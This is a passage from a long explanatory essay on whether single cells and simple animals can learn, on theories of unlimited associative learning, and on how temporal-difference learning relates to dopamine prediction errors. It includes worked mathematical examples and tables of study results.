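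Claims of associative learning need other checks. If a cell starts to flinch at a vibration after several vibrations that ended in a shock, the shocks may have made it more reactive in general or changed the water around it. A comparison group should therefore get the two stimuli at separate times, as in the slug and sea anemone experiments. In 1967 the psychologist Robert Rescorla pointed out that this comparison group could learn that a vibration means no shock is coming, which would hide any general rise in reactivity. He recommended delivering both stimuli at random, so that the vibration doesn't predict whether a shock will come.

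### Habituation in slime molds and plants

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime molds cross a bridge of gel to reach food. Some of the bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime molds avoid but which were harmless at the doses used. Slime molds on these bridges hesitated at first, but after five days they crossed about as fast as those on plain gel. Slime molds used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. After two days without the bitter substance, they avoided it again. The slime molds therefore passed both tests for habituation.

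*Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that a slime mold can pass on its habituation by fusing with another slime mold. Slime molds that get used to salt also absorb some of it, and Dussutour's laboratory later found that loading them with salt had the same effect as training, so the untrained partner may just be receiving salt.

Slime molds also keep track of time. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed them to three short spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals, and the molds slowed down during each one. The air then stayed warm and moist, but many of them still slowed down when the next cold spell was due. The team explained this with a model in which many chemical cycles of different speeds run inside the cell, and the cold spells bring the cycles with a matching period into step. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell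 motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports anticipation in a much smaller cell. Anticipating a rhythm takes memory, but it doesn't require linking two different events.

The evidence from plants is weaker. *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when something disturbs it. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted plants about 15 centimeters onto foam, and the plants stopped folding their leaves. They still folded them when the researchers shook the pots, and some did not respond to drops as long as 28 days later. The psychologist Robert Biegler replied in 2018 that this was insufficient evidence of habituation. One difficulty is that shaking may be a stronger stimulus than a fall and might get a response even from a fatigued plant, although fatigue probably would not last four weeks.

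### What *Stentor* does when someone taps its dish

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped single cell about a millimeter long. It anchors itself to surfaces in ponds and sweeps food into its mouth with cilia. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball, and it can't feed until it stretches out again. In the late 1960s David Wood found that *Stentor* gradually stops contracting when mild jolts are repeated. The cells still contracted in response to a stronger jolt or a flash of light. The decline depended on how many jolts they had received rather than how often they had contracted, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

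The largest study of this behavior is *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, by Ramdas and colleagues (2026). They gave cells 60 taps, a rest of one to five hours and then 60 more taps, and scored 1,200 cells under 12 schedules. With a minute between taps, a typical cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the chance had recovered to about 70% of its original level, and it then halved in 36% fewer taps. Many animals also habituate faster the second time.

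Relearning could look faster if the cells had not fully recovered, because they would start the second series partway down the same curve. To check this, Ramdas and colleagues compared how fast the response was falling in each series at moments when the cells were equally likely to contract. The two series differed under all 12 schedules, and one of the study's reviewers, who had long suspected incomplete recovery, accepted that it could not explain the result.

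The recovery times are also evidence against fatigue. A tired cell should need more rest after rapid taps than after the same number of slow ones, but *Stentor* needed less. After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had recovered 70% of their response, while those tapped every three minutes had recovered only 33%.

Wood's later recordings suggested that habituation changes the touch-sensitive channels in the cell's membrane, so *Stentor* may become less sensitive to the taps. This can still count as learning, even though it alters sensation, because it depends on experience, helps the cell keep feeding and wears off over hours. A single cell also has no clear boundary between sensing a tap and responding to it.

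According to UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026), *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. The resemblance has limits. Drugs that block protein synthesis usually impair long-term memory in animals. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that in *Stentor* these drugs sped up habituation and made the memory last longer.

### How a few molecules can produce habituation

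Habituation needs very little machinery. Imagine that every tap makes a cell produce some of a molecule that inhibits contraction, and that the molecule slowly breaks down. Let $I_n$ be the amount present just before tap number $n$. Each tap adds an amount $a$, and a fraction $d$ of the total survives until the next tap, so

$$I_{n+1} = d\,(I_n + a), \qquad R_n = \frac{1}{1+I_n},$$

where $R_n$ is the chance that the cell contracts at tap $n$. Suppose that $a$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.9. The cell always contracts at the first tap, when there is no inhibitor. By the fourth tap its chance of contracting is 45%, and it eventually levels off at 18%, where each tap adds just as much inhibitor as breaks down before the next one. If the taps stop for 30 times the usual interval, most of the inhibitor disappears and the chance returns to 83%. If the inhibitor acts only on the cell's sense of touch, a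 flash of light will still make it contract.

This model is too simple for *Stentor*. It predicts slower recovery after rapid taps, because they leave more inhibitor behind. It also can't produce truly faster relearning, because at any given chance of contracting, the amount of inhibitor is the same in both series, so the response must fall at the same rate.

A slower molecule can fix the relearning. Suppose it builds up during the first series, lasts for hours and doubles the amount of inhibitor that each tap produces. Even if all the inhibitor has gone by the start of the second series, the cell now habituates faster:

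| Tap | Chance of contracting, first series | Chance of contracting, second series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 54% | 37% |
| 4 | 45% | 29% |
| 5 | 39% | 24% |
| After many taps | 18% | 10% |

*An illustration with $d = 0.9$, and with $a = 0.5$ in the first series and $a = 1$ in the second.*

Ramdas and colleagues favor such a chain, in which a fast memory feeds a slower one. *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, a 2025 conference talk, also reported that a model with separate timescales explained recovery in *Stentor* better than one in which cells switch between two states. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal gene circuits that could let cells habituate and learn in other simple ways.

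People remember more from several spaced study sessions than from one long one, and chemistry inside cells can produce a similar effect. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues tested two human cell lines, one from kidney and one from a tumor of nerve tissue. They had engineered the cells to make a light-emitting protein when CREB, which switches on genes for lasting memory in slugs and mice, became active. Four short pulses of a drug that starts this pathway produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one long pulse. Blocking CREB removed the difference. The kidney cells had no behavior to improve, so they didn't learn anything useful, but the experiment shows that the benefit of spacing can come from reactions inside a cell, without a network of neurons.

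### Did biologists dismiss conditioning in single cells too soon?

*Paramecium* is a single-celled organism that swims with cilia and eats bacteria. In the early 1950s Beatrice Gelber, a psychology student at Indiana University, repeatedly dipped a wire into a drop of liquid containing *Paramecium aurelia*, coating the wire with bacteria on every third dip. Afterwards more cells clung to a clean wire than before training. This did not happen with cells that had been exposed only to a bare wire or had received no training. She later found that the cells did not approach the wire in the dark, and that they could remember their training for up to 12 hours.

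Donald Jensen, another psychologist, objected in 1957 that the wire left bacteria behind and that the cells were gathering where the food was. He found large numbers of bacteria near the wire after training. Gelber replied that she stirred the liquid between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she did. Two other researchers, Katz and Deterline, then repeated her experiment. They reproduced her result, but it disappeared when they stirred the liquid vigorously after the last training trial. Most later reviews either ignored Gelber or dismissed her.

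Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, argue that this was a mistake. Their best reply is that if stirring spreads bacteria everywhere, food no longer depends on the wire, and animals also stop responding to a signal when the reward is just as common without it. The psychologist James McConnell had argued more simply that a well-trained rat might also refuse to run its maze if someone shook it first.

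Gershman and colleagues also think critics held these experiments to an unfair standard. In 1906 Herbert Spencer Jennings described how another species, *Stentor roeseli*, responds to continued irritation by bending away, reversing its cilia, contracting, and finally letting go and swimming off. Experts stopped believing him after a later attempt to reproduce this failed, but that attempt had used the wrong species. In 2019 researchers using the right one largely confirmed his account. Gershman said in The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* that the criticism of Gelber stuck because people were already inclined to think single cells couldn't learn.

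Jensen's objection could still be right, even if prejudice may explain why people accepted it so readily. Gelber's bare-wire group never received bacteria, so comparing the trained cells with that group can't rule out an effect of leftover food. Animals that receive rewards without the signal usually lose a learned response gradually, if at all, but a single stir abolished this response. Leftover food is a simpler explanation. The failure in the dark is the best evidence for Gelber's interpretation, because cells attracted by leftover food should find it without light, unless darkness changes how they swim.

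A better experiment avoids food. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, put single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* in tiny glass tubes on top of a loudspeaker. Each trial was a four-second vibration with an electric shock during the last two seconds. A shock makes *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin, and the cells increasingly did this as soon as the vibration began, before the shock. Ten cells that got vibrations and shocks at separate times showed no such increase.

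Hennessey and colleagues also used Rescorla's random control. Fifteen cells that got vibrations and shocks at random responded to the vibration much less than fifteen that always got the two together. The trained cells stopped jerking when the shocks stopped, and they learned again when the shocks resumed. In another test, the cells learned to respond to whichever of two pitches came with a shock. Training still seemed to help a day later, though that comparison involved only five trained and five untrained cells.

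The usual objections don't apply, because both groups received the same stimuli in the same kind of tube. But the whole study used only 155 cells, and other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results. Some apparent learning in such cells has turned out to be something else. *Paramecium* seems to learn to escape a narrow tube, because it gets faster at swimming down and out. But in a similar test by Hinkle and Wood, *Stentor* swam downward more often even when the exit was at the top.

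Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes the evidence for associative learning in cells as "highly suggestive." *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, a review of *Paramecium* as a model for neuroscience, calls the organism's learning abilities "still somewhat unclear." The more reserved view seems right for now. A large repetition of the 1979 experiment with automatic scoring would be more useful than further argument about Gelber.

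### Newer claims about amoebae, *Stentor* and peas

*Amoeba proteus* normally crawls toward the negative side of an electric field. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, placed a chemical attractant on the positive side while the field was on. When they later applied the field alone, many of the amoebae crawled toward the positive side and kept doing so for tens of minutes. In ordinary conditioning the signal starts out neutral, but the field already steered the amoebae before training. The experiment may therefore show only that a cell can temporarily reverse its reaction to a field, not that it can learn what an arbitrary signal predicts.

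In 2026 Gershman and colleagues reported associative learning in *Stentor*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells received a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, every 45 seconds. A weak tap on its own makes few cells contract. Over about the first ten pairs, the number of cells that contracted at the weak tap rose, and then it declined. Habituation alone would have made it decline from the start.

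The early rise might mean that the cells had learned to expect the strong tap, or that strong taps make *Stentor* more reactive to any tap for a while. Giving other cells the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times would help distinguish these explanations, but Refractor's account mentions no such group. The result is promising because *Stentor* is easy to test in large numbers, so other laboratories should be able to check it soon.

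The best-known claim that plants can learn has weaker support. In 2016 Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes for three days, with a fan that blew shortly before a light came on. For some seedlings the fan and the light were in the same arm of the Y, and for others in opposite arms. When only the fan ran, most seedlings grew into the arm where the light would have come on. In 2020 Kasey Markel published a repeat of the experiment with more plants, scored by people who did not know how each plant had been trained, and found no sign of learning. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his procedure was unsuitable for testing the claim. Without an independent replication, the original result gives little reason to believe that peas learn by association.

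### What learning without neurons implies

Slime molds, *Stentor* and animals belong to lineages that separated more than a billion years ago. They may have inherited habituation from a single-celled common ancestor or evolved it separately. Either way, habituation could evolve without neurons. Separate origins would also suggest that it evolves easily, as one would expect if it requires only an inhibitor that builds up slowly.

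It is uncertain whether associative learning also came before neurons. It seems chemically possible. The sea slug's coincidence-detecting enzyme works inside a single neuron, and Gershman and colleagues list cAMP and the enzyme it activates among the molecules that *Paramecium* shares with animals. If *Paramecium* learns by association, it must store the memory without synapses. That would make it more plausible that neurons store memories internally, as Gallistel, one of Gershman's coauthors, has proposed, though neurons could still store them differently from *Paramecium*.

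If single cells turn out not to learn by association, neurons might have been necessary for associative learning. But it still wouldn't have required a brain, since sea anemones can do it with a nerve net. Neurons may have mattered mostly because they gave animals far more signals to connect. A single cell can detect touch, light and some chemicals, but it can't grow a separate connection for every combination of them.

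For engineers, habituation was never an obstacle. A program can do it with one number that rises at each stimulus and shrinks over time.

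## Was open-ended associative learning a major step of its own?

A sea anemone can learn that a light comes before a shock, but a honeybee can learn the meaning of a whole combination of visual features and use what it has learned to learn something else. Ginsburg and Jablonka think a major evolutionary transition separates these two kinds of learning. If so, the honeybee's kind could be a hard step even though the anemone's kind doesn't require a brain.

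### Limited and unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka argued in *The evolution of associative learning* (2010) that the first associative learning needed "only small modifications" to memory mechanisms that animals already had, and may have arisen in several groups in parallel. Their 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, focuses on a more powerful form, which they call unlimited associative learning and also use as a marker of consciousness. Browning and Veit explain in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness* (2021) that the book contrasts this form with limited associative learning, which works only with simple stimuli and actions.

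*The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) gives two examples of animals with limited learning. The sea slug *Aplysia* can only change the strength of reflexes it already has. The roundworm *C. elegans* can learn about the separate features of a stimulus, but Bronfman and colleagues knew of no evidence that it could learn about a combination of features as distinct from the individual features.

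An animal can learn about far more things if it can learn about combinations of features. If it can detect 30 features, each either present or absent, it has 30 things to learn about when it takes them one at a time, but 2<sup>30</sup>, or more than a billion, when it learns about combinations. "Unlimited" means only that an animal could never work through all the possibilities in its lifetime.

The 2016 paper lists three requirements: the stimuli or actions must be compound, they must be new to the animal, and what the animal learns must be able to support further learning. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) adds learning across a gap in time and the ability to revise values quickly.

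| Ability | What the animal learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New compound stimuli | What a combination means, apart from its parts | Honeybees learn the value of combinations of visual features |
| New actions | A movement or sequence that is not a reflex | Rats learn to press a lever for food |
| Gaps in time | That a cue predicts something after the cue has ended | Rabbits can do this, but damage to the hippocampus impairs it |
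| Second-order learning | That a new cue predicts a cue with a learned meaning | Honeybees learn about one smell from another that they already associate with sugar |
| Revaluation | That an outcome is now better or worse than before | Rats press a lever less after its food has made them ill |

Birch and colleagues argue that these abilities depend on one another in nature. An animal that glimpses part of a predator has to associate the part with the whole. If the whole already means danger, making this association is a kind of second-order learning. To tell two patterns apart, the animal must remember the first while it examines the second, and the same memory can link a cue to an outcome that comes later. A predator may move into a good feeding place, so the animal must also be able to revise what it has learned.

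### The proposed architecture

Bronfman and colleagues think that unlimited associative learning requires three connected systems. One combines separate features into a single pattern. Another assigns value according to the state of the body, so that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The third stores patterns in memory. Suppose an animal touches a hard, round, black ball and then finds food:

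1. The sensory system combines "hard," "round" and "black," and compares the result with what the animal expected to perceive.
2. The food activates the value system.
3. An association system compares the food with the reward the animal expected. The bigger the surprise, the more it strengthens the link between the ball and the action that followed.
4. The memory system stores the pattern, so the ball can trigger the same action next time.

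The animal also needs to know which changes it caused. Its motor system therefore sends a copy of each command to its sensory systems, which can then discount the effects of the animal's own movements.

Bronfman and colleagues assign much of this work in insects to the mushroom bodies and the central complex, two structures in the middle of the brain. In vertebrates they assign it to the cortex, the hippocampus and several deeper regions, and in octopuses to two lobes that together function like the hippocampus. Their proposal is a diagram of functions, and one piece of tissue could carry out several of them. It explains why a sea slug, whose integrating circuits seem unspecialized, might be a limited learner, but it doesn't show how difficult the extra parts were to evolve.

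### Where it occurs and how often it evolved

Birch and colleagues conjecture that unlimited associative learning exists in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Other molluscs, segmented worms and roundworms seem to lack it. This pattern suggests that it evolved separately three times. Ginsburg and Jablonka used the fossil brains of arthropods and vertebrates to date two of these origins to the middle of the Cambrian.

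Three origins would be strong evidence that the step was easy for animals that already had neurons and simpler learning. The earlier calculation compared an easy innovation, averaging two origins per planet, with one averaging 0.1. A second origin favored the easy innovation by 14 to 1, and at least three origins would favor it by about 230 to 1.

But the three origins may not be fully independent. Bronfman and colleagues also report that biologists believe the mushroom bodies and central complex share an ancestry with the vertebrate hippocampus and basal ganglia. If insects and vertebrates inherited these structures from a common ancestor, much of the necessary machinery may have evolved only once. The octopus is a better example of a separate origin, because its large brain evolved independently. Browning and Veit report that the book allows for two or three origins.

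It is also unclear which animals have the ability. Birch (2019) reviewed the book in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* and objected that nobody had directly tested any animal for all the required abilities together. Honeybees can learn about new visual combinations, and they can do second-order learning with smells, but no one had checked whether they can do second-order learning with new combinations, as the definition required. Writing together a year later, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka acknowledged the same gap even for rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish.

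The evidence that other animals lack the ability is weaker still, since few researchers have looked. Pond snails can do second-order learning with simple tastes, but Birch and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested whether snails can tell combinations of stimuli apart. If snails and worms turned out to have every part of the ability, it might have evolved once, in an early bilaterian.

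### Is it really one package?

Abilities that had to appear together would be harder to evolve than abilities that could appear one at a time. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution*, lists second-order learning and learning across a time gap among the features of associative learning shared across the bilaterians, and takes this as a sign of a common origin. If Bennett is right, at least two of the five abilities are much older than Ginsburg and Jablonka's transition.

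Barron and colleagues divide the abilities differently. They attribute "patterning," or learning that a combination means something different from its parts, to worms with simple brains. They link learning across a time gap to the feedback loops of insect brains, where a signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone. On this account, learning about combinations came first, and the package evolved in at least two stages.

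Birch and colleagues expect the abilities to go together but do not claim that the correlation is perfect. They propose a good test. Damage to the hippocampus impairs learning across a time gap, so if the abilities go together, it should also impair second-order learning and learning about new combinations. That result could show that the abilities share machinery in mammals, but not that they evolved together, because evolution could have added each one separately to an existing brain region.

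In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) propose that advanced abilities evolved through adjustments to mechanisms for learning and for "chunking," or grouping information into larger units, rather than through a single transition. If each adjustment was useful, no improbable step was necessary.

### Did learning cause the Cambrian explosion?

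Many of the main animal groups first appear in the fossil record during the Cambrian explosion, a period of rapid diversification. Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2010 paper proposes that associative learning was one of the causes. An animal that learns can exploit a new food or habitat within its own lifetime, before its species has adapted genetically. Learning would also have intensified the arms race between predators and prey, and the book gives unlimited associative learning an especially large role in that race.

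Learning also brought problems. An animal that has learned to flee from a vibration will often flee from harmless ones, because a false alarm does less harm than an injury. Frequent alarms cause stress, which uses energy and makes disease more likely. Birch and colleagues therefore predict that active forgetting and better control of stress evolved alongside learning, and that the genes involved should show signs of this.

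They concede that experiments can't test the claim that learning drove the explosion. Finding the predicted genes would show that learning had drawbacks, but animals would have faced those drawbacks whether or not learning caused the explosion. In *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity*, Chipman describes the explosion as a cascade of linked events with many causes. Learning fits that account better as one contributor than as the main driver.

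Simple associative learning may also have evolved too early to have triggered the Cambrian explosion. If sea anemones and jellyfish inherited it from an ancestor they share with us, it existed at least 40 million years before the Cambrian on the younger timescale and about 170 million years before on the older one. Unlimited associative learning could still have been the trigger, but nobody can date it independently of the brains that supposedly produced it.

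As with the first brains, large effects in the Cambrian would not show how improbable learning was.

### Two other ways to divide up the history

Barron and colleagues object to defining evolutionary transitions by new abilities. If an ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it. If it was useful only because of what it later made possible, its origin remains a mystery, since evolution can't plan ahead. They define transitions by how information flows through a nervous system instead:

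- **Decentralized:** signals travel through a nerve net, as in *Hydra*.
- **Centralized:** signals pass mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the muscles, as in flatworms.
- **Recurrent:** the output of one stage feeds back into earlier stages, as in insects.
- **Laminated:** the parallel, interacting loops that vertebrates and octopuses have.
- **Reflective:** the system can represent and change its own flow of information, as in humans.

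Each change could have begun as a way to save resources. A loop, for example, lets the same neurons process a signal repeatedly, whereas a one-way network would need extra layers of cells. Signals can also linger in the loop, which makes learning across a time gap possible. In that case, no stage would have required foresight or an exceptional accident. Barron and colleagues offer such explanations as accounts of how the transitions could have happened and acknowledge that the details are speculative. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, considers their scheme complementary to Ginsburg and Jablonka's, because the two lists roughly match and each explains a different side of the same process.

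Macquarie University's *New research*, which announces Barron and colleagues' paper, suggests that AI has "a long way to go" before it joins the list. But the paper notes that ordinary computers already have a form of reflection, the last feature on the list, because a program can rewrite its own instructions, although programmers seldom use this ability. Engineers therefore had a version of reflection before they could match an insect's learning.

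*A brief history of intelligence* (2023), by the entrepreneur and independent researcher Max Bennett, gives a third history. It names five breakthroughs on the way to humans: steering in early bilaterians, reinforcement learning in early vertebrates, simulating actions before taking them in early mammals, modeling minds in early primates, and language in early humans. Steering means moving toward good things and away from bad ones. For example, a roundworm will cross a copper barrier, which it dislikes, if the smell of food on the other side is strong enough.

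Unlimited associative learning has no place of its own in Bennett's scheme, which groups associative learning with steering, though anemones and jellyfish can apparently do it too. *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future* presents brain evolution as a source of lessons for engineers, but slides by Bennett (2024) that match each stage to an algorithm have only a question mark for early bilaterians. Engineers also don't have to follow the order of the breakthroughs, since language models learn from text without first learning to steer a body.

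### Do machines have these abilities?

According to Browning and Veit, Ginsburg and Jablonka's book accepts that people could build artificial systems capable of unlimited associative learning. In *The origin of consciousness*, Ginsburg and Jablonka credit MuZero, a game-playing program, with a "superhuman ability to learn" because it mastered chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games. They don't check MuZero against each of their requirements for unlimited associative learning, but doing so is fairly easy.

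Learning about combinations is the most demanding. Suppose yellow flowers contain sugar, and so do blue ones, but flowers with both colors do not. A single artificial unit gives yellow a strength $w_y$ and blue a strength $w_b$, and responds if the total is above a threshold $\theta$. It should ignore flowers with neither color, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It must respond to each color alone, so both $w_y$ and $w_b$ must be greater than $\theta$. But then

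$$w_y + w_b > 2\theta \geq \theta,$$

and the unit also responds to flowers with both colors. No choice of strengths solves the problem.

One extra unit solves this problem. Suppose both strengths are 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the extra unit is active only when both colors are present and subtracts 2. Yellow or blue alone still gives 1, which is above the threshold, while the two together give 0, which is below it. An engineer can add that unit by hand, but nobody could add one for each of a billion combinations. The network has to learn which combinations matter, and backpropagation can train it to do so.

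The other abilities are simpler to provide:

- **New actions:** a reinforcement learning program can put basic moves together into sequences that nobody programmed.
- **Gaps in time:** a computer can store a cue for as long as necessary, and a network with feedback loops can keep it active.
- **Second-order learning:** temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction by means of the next one, so a cue that already predicts reward can give value to an earlier cue.
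- **Revaluation:** a program that stores only "pressing the lever is worth 5" must press again and be disappointed before it changes. A program that separately stores "pressing gives food" and "food is worth 5" can change the second entry at once.

Engineers therefore needed only general-purpose tools for unlimited associative learning: a good way to train networks with several layers, memory, and methods for learning from reward. Animals may still combine these abilities more efficiently. Barron and colleagues note that honeybees can navigate their surroundings after a few short learning flights, whereas game-playing programs have typically needed vast amounts of practice.

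## Is the brain's reward signal the algorithm that engineers found?

Computer scientists worked out temporal-difference learning, the method that gives machines second-order learning, in the 1980s. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that some neurons in monkeys seemed to perform the same calculation. If they were right, evolution and engineers arrived at the same rule, but some neuroscientists now think the brain uses a different one.

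### From blocking to prediction errors

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming, then added a light to the noise before each shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, even though a shock followed it every time, because the noise already predicted the shock. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain that this effect, called blocking, ruled out the idea that animals link any two events that occur close together. If the experimenter changes the outcome when adding the new cue, for example by making a reward bigger, animals do learn about the cue.

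Hebb's rule can't explain blocking, because the light and the shock are active together and the link between them should grow. In 1972 Robert Rescorla, who had recommended the random control for conditioning experiments, and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that does explain it. In its simplest form, each cue that is present changes its prediction $V$ by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{total}}),$$

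where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the outcome and $V_{\text{total}}$ adds up the predictions of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the prediction error. Engineers use the same formula, under the name "delta rule," to train artificial neurons, as LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* notes.

Suppose a light always comes before a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light's prediction rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and the prediction rises to 0.19. After $n$ trials the prediction is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 0.65 after ten. On the next trial, the error is 0.35 if the reward comes and −0.65 if it doesn't.

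If we add a tone to the light, the two cues share the remaining 0.35, so the tone's share never rises above about 0.17. It would have reached 0.5 if we had presented both cues from the start. If the light already predicted the whole reward, the tone would gain nothing, as in Kamin's experiment.

### Learning from the next prediction

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment. It therefore has no way to represent when a reward should arrive, and it can't explain second-order learning. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved both problems by comparing predictions at successive moments. The error in temporal-difference learning is

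$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

or the reward, plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then changes the current prediction by $\alpha\delta_t$. It doesn't have to wait for the reward, since a change in its own expectations is enough to learn from.

The earlier example, with no discount ($\gamma = 1$), now has an error at two moments in each trial. If the animal can't tell when the light will come on, its prediction just before the light is 0, and the light is a pleasant surprise.

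| Event | Error on the first trial | Error after 10 trials | Error after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Reward arrives | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Reward fails to arrive | 0 | −0.65 | −1 |

The surprise moves from the reward to the light, and it can move back further if a tone always comes before the light. On the first trial the tone gains no value, because the light isn't yet worth anything. On the second trial the light is worth 0.1, so the tone's value rises to 0.01. After ten trials the tone is worth 0.26, although no reward has ever come directly after it.

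### The monkey recordings

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to large parts of the brain, especially the striatum, which is involved in choosing actions. Wolfram Schultz spent years recording these neurons in monkeys. Peter Dayan realized that their activity looked like a prediction error known from AI, according to the British Neuroscience Association. With Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski, he built a model on those recordings (Montague et al., 1996).

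The best-known statement of the idea is *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). In the experiments behind it, monkeys saw a flash of light before receiving a bit of apple or juice (The Transmitter, *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*). At first the dopamine neurons ignored the light and fired faster when the juice arrived. After training they fired faster at the light instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate. These increases and decreases match the positive and negative errors in the table above.

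The match was striking but incomplete. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way. The neurons also fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much more than it can fall. A disappointment with an error of −0.65 therefore can't produce a drop as large as the burst for a pleasant surprise of +0.65. *An Imperfect Dopaminergic Error Signal Can Drive Temporal-Difference Learning* uses a simulated network to argue that a lopsided signal like this is still good enough to learn from.

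Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does by repeating the blocking experiment in rats. When the reward arrived, they used light to activate dopamine neurons they had made light-sensitive. The rats then learned about the second cue, which blocking would normally prevent, so an artificial error was enough to make them learn. Other researchers found that switching dopamine neurons off has the same effect as a disappointment.

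### Did engineers find the rule on their own?

Sutton and Barto published the method years before anyone interpreted the recordings of dopamine neurons this way, so they could not have copied it from the neurons. By 1992 a program was already using the method to learn backgammon. But Sutton and Barto did use what psychologists knew about animals. Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and experiments on conditioning inspired them both, according to course material from the University of Edinburgh. They used blocking and second-order learning to work out what a good rule had to do.

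So they had help from animal behavior but none from the brain's wiring. An earlier engineer, Arthur Samuel, had less help. In 1959 he described a checkers program that adjusted its rating of each position toward its rating of positions a few moves later. This is the central idea of temporal-difference learning, and Samuel did not connect it to research on how animals learn. The idea seems to come naturally to anyone who wants a program to learn from results that come many moves after the decisions that caused them.

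Engineers clearly came first with a later refinement, distributional reinforcement learning. It stores the whole range of likely rewards for each situation, whereas ordinary temporal-difference learning stores only their average. If a cue brings ten drops of juice half the time and nothing otherwise, the average is five drops, the same as for a cue that always brings five. An optimistic unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones will settle on a prediction $V$ for the first cue where $3(10 - V) = V$, which is 7.5 drops. A pessimistic unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. For the cue that always brings five drops, every unit settles at five, so the spread between the units shows how risky a cue is.

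AI researchers had popularized distributional reinforcement learning before Will Dabney and colleagues looked for it in the brain. In 2020, Dabney's team reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be before they signal that it is better than expected, as they would if some used higher predictions than others. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes this as a suggestion that dopamine "could implement" the distributional method. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* adds evidence from the striatum of mice, where one class of neurons mostly represents the high end of the range of rewards and another the low end. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted this arrangement but left the representation of the average intact.

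### Learning backward from rewards

Not all dopamine signals fit the theory. Dopamine neurons that signal to different parts of the brain behave differently, and some respond to threats or movements. Dopamine also affects learning about events that involve no reward. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the reward should no longer be a surprise.

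In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a different rule, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri compares it to falling ill after eating at a new restaurant. You look back for a likely cause, and then avoid the restaurant. In ANCCR an animal likewise learns how often a reward had the cue before it, and dopamine marks the events that are important enough to look back from. To predict the future, the animal converts what it has learned with Bayes' rule:

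$$P(\text{reward after cue}) = P(\text{cue before reward}) \times \frac{\text{rate of rewards}}{\text{rate of cues}}.$$

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and a reward follows it 10 times, with no other rewards. Every reward had a tone before it, so the backward probability is 1. Multiplying that by the ratio of rewards to tones, 10/100, gives the correct forward prediction of 10%.

The two theories make different predictions for rewards that are far apart in time. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. They counted a mouse as having learned once it reliably licked before the sugar water arrived.

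| Gap between trials | Average trials to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

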